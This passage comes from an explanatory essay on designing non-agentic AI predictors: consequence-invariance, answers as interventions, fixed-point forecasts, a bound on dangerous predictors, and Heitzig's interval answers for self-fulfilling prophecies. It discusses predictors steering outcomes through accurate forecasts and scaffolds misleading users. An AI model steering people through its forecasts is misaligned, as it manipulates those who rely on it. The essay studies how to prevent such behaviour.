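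Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Let σ be any relabeling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such relabeling, where *y* is the event and *x* is the context. They prove that the posterior has this property. A partly trained predictor usually won't, because its errors are uneven, so they require only that the training process treat relabeled predictors alike.

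The main example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and whatever probability between 25% and 75% the predictor forecasts for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 using only accurate forecasts, by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

Swapping left and right rules this out, because the forecasts at −5 and 5 must mirror each other. A predictor that pulls the number toward 10 on one side must pull it equally hard toward −10 on the other. It can still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves that behavior unchanged. How much the condition rules out depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues don't analyze this, and they admit that the condition is hard to check by observing a predictor's answers.

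### Forecasting an answer's effects

The predictor still has to know what its answers would cause. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an *intervention*, which the predictor sets directly in its model, as the printer search had to do with the user's approval. An answer of 90% then doesn't count as evidence that the startup's product is good. In symbols, the predictor estimates

*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)),

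the probability of *y* if the scaffold releases *q*. The intervention can change the predictor's estimate of what investors will do next, but not its view of the product.

Developers could teach this with small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the result, but no training signal may pass back through the released answer. The predictor can then learn that announcing 40% would give the founder a 31% chance, but its loss depends only on how close its estimate is to the posterior, not on whether she succeeds. The predictor still learns how people react to its answers, but the third condition for steering fails because its score no longer depends on what they do.

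The scaffold then looks for a fixed point:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*)).

If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the answer that comes closest. For the dam whose owners make repairs only if they read a forecast of 5% or more, the closest answer is 5%, which would lead them to make the repair and lower the risk to 1%.

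The scaffold can therefore steer people even though training gives the predictor no incentive to do so. In this design, the steering follows written rules, which are easier to inspect than what a neural network has learned.

A scaffold with goals of its own could still misuse honest predictions. The printer search could use the predictor to estimate how likely the user is to approve each list, then return the list that omits the cheaper model. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes a software patch and uses the predictor to check whether the patch might interrupt an essential service. Such a check would stop the shorter printer list only if the designers had counted misleading the user as a harm.

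### The safety bound

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers through the scaffold's safety check would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit *A*, compared with never answering. They measure the increase using the posterior, so the definition can miss a danger if the dataset contains no evidence of it.

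The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when their settings are still random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, and in each band it is at most *C* times the original share. Suppose there are just two bands:

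| Band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 |
| Lower loss | 0.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 20 |

Here *R* is 1 in a million and *C* is 20, so the bound is 20 in a million. The actual chance is 2 in a million.

The bound is useful only if both *C* and *R* are small enough. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous before training and half were dangerous afterward, *C* would be 500 million and the bound would be 50%. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly, and the argument that they are small is informal.

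The case for a small *R* is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming each of 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies. If 1% of predictors would make each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that predictors with goals of their own are an exponentially small part of all possible predictors.

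But the errors may not be independent. If a predictor can't recognize a slow kind of manipulation, that one gap could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share of such predictors could be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The calculation therefore suggests how rare elaborate plots might be, but it doesn't estimate how often a single gap causes many errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous predictors could be more common if the errors were easy to make together without much effect on the loss.

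The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that favors harmful predictors. Training might still favor them for another reason, for example if goals without a time limit are simpler. Bengio and colleagues treat such effects as accidental correlations and argue that they should be small. They also require training to include many questions about harm, so that false answers to them raise the loss.

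Developers could try to disprove the claim about *R* by searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R* is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small.

The argument has other unproved premises:

- **The safety check is good enough.** The posterior itself must give safe results over a whole series of answers. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.3, all ten would pass a limit of 0.5. If the increases added up, they would turn a 1% risk into about 17%.
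- **Withholding an answer is safe.** A doctor who gets no warning may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect one.
- **The starting point is neutral.** Nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to make honest answers cause harm.

If these premises held and training reached the posterior exactly, safety would follow without any estimate of *C* or *R*. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces on the way to the posterior.

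Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and scaffolds that act as agents. They also leave open whether predictors remain safe when several interact. For example, two predictors could lead each other to a self-fulfilling answer, as the two banks' oracles did.

### Answering with a set

When several answers would each come true if given, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold's rules choose among them. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, found by a fixed rule that doesn't consider which outcome is better.

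Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set *C*. A simple rule would require *f*(*C*) to lie within *C*, but many sets satisfy it. The startup's oracle could report just 0.1 or just 0.9, so it would still have to choose between them. It could also report every probability from 0 to 1, which would always be correct but would give the founder no information.

Heitzig's stricter condition considers what readers might do with the set. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" may decide that 0.2 is about right and act on that. The answer should still be correct if she does, and it shouldn't include any probability that no reading of it would bring about. This leads to the operator

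*F*(*C*) = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

which collects the results of every way of narrowing down *C*, including ignoring it altogether. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if *F*(*C*) = *C*.

Adding values to *C* gives readers more ways to narrow the set down, so it never removes values from *F*(*C*). The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest strongly self-consistent set, called the *least fixed point*, which the oracle reports. If people's reactions don't affect the event, this set contains only one probability, the ordinary forecast.

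The method also works for the dam, where no single forecast can be right. Giving no forecast leaves the risk at 30%, and announcing 30% lowers it to 1%. Every report leads to one of these two figures, so the oracle reports the set containing both. This gives the owners more information than the scaffold's forecast of 5%.

### Two answers for the founder

To apply this to the startup, Heitzig has to specify how people react to a range. He assumes that uncertainty draws the founder's chance of success back toward 40%, her chance if there is no answer. If the range has midpoint *m* and width *w*, her chance becomes

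*f*(*C*) = (1 − 0.6*w*) *g*(*m*) + 0.6*w* × 0.4,

where *g*(*m*) is her chance after the single forecast *m*.

The oracle builds its answer from the bottom up:

1. It starts with the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. Her chance is then 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set.
2. If people hear 0.40, her chance becomes 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31.
3. People could now settle on 0.31 alone, which leads to 0.23, or keep both values in mind, which leads to 0.27. The oracle adds both results.
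4. It keeps adding results in this way. The values approach 0.10, and the oracle includes that limit.

The final set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some separate points between there and 0.40. It does not include 0.80 or 0.90, because the process starts below 0.80 and moves down.

This set would be awkward to announce, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only an unbroken interval. His interval theorem has two conditions. A higher single forecast must never lower the actual chance, and small changes in the forecast must not make it jump. Announcing a range must also never produce a chance outside those that the single forecasts within it would produce. The answer is then the interval between *a*, the chance with no answer, and the value that the sequence

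*a*, *g*(*a*), *g*(*g*(*a*)), …

approaches. For the founder, the sequence falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so these are the two ends of the interval. The startup example actually breaks the second condition for some very high ranges. Announcing 0.95 to 1 gives her a 92.7% chance, although every single forecast in that range would give her at least 93.3%. But this doesn't affect the lower part of the scale, and the least interval is still 0.10 to 0.40.

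Heitzig also offers an *even-handed* version, which starts with 0.40 and all three self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90. It then adds results in the same way until the set stops growing. For the founder, this gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

A list of only the three self-fulfilling forecasts would be more informative but wrong once announced. Under Heitzig's formula, the founder would have about a 41% chance after hearing all three, which isn't on the list.

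### What a wide interval tells the caller

The set is useful because the oracle can't choose an answer that serves its own goals. The scaffold finds the set by following the rule, and the predictor only estimates how people would react to each possible report. Heitzig therefore suggests the method as one of the audited rules in Bengio and colleagues' design, although their scaffold would have to release a set instead of a single probability.

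The rule still affects what happens to the founder:

| Report | Her chance of success afterward |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 22% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 41% |
| 0.90 | 90% |

A designer who chooses the even-handed version gives the founder nearly twice the chance she would have with the least interval. The designer makes this choice once for all questions, so it is hard to tailor to one founder, but its effects aren't neutral.

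Suppose she should leave her job only if the startup has a better than even chance. If she hears the interval from 0.10 to 0.40, she can conclude that she should stay, but hearing it also lowers her chance from 40% to 22%. Hearing the interval from 0.10 to 0.90 hardly changes her chance, but she can't tell from it whether to leave. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on what people believe, so she might talk to her investors before she decides.

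The least interval is also sensitive to the starting point, which is her chance without an answer. If that chance were 79% and the interval theorem's conditions held, the oracle would report 0.10 to 0.79. At 81%, it would report 0.81 to 0.90. A two-point error in estimating that chance could therefore turn a very encouraging report into a vague one.

A scaffold designed to choose the least harmful self-fulfilling forecast would probably report 0.90, giving the founder a 90% chance. Using Heitzig's rule means giving up that benefit to avoid judging which outcome is better. This makes sense when people disagree about the outcome or don't trust whoever would write the scaffold's rules, but less so for a bank run, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. If a newspaper could make the risk of a run either 10% or 90% by forecasting it, reporting "10% to 90%" might frighten depositors into withdrawing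 their money.

A wide interval is more useful than a single estimate to a program that has to be cautious. If the predicted risk of harm from an action runs from 1% to 8% and the limit is 5%, the program could refer the decision to a person. Given only an estimate of 4%, it would go ahead.

All these answers depend on knowing how people would react to reports they have never received. With endpoints rounded to two decimal places, an oracle has 5,151 possible intervals, and each answer reveals the result of only one. Under the interval theorem's conditions, choosing an answer requires only people's reactions to single forecasts and to no answer, a much smaller set. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate unobserved reactions.
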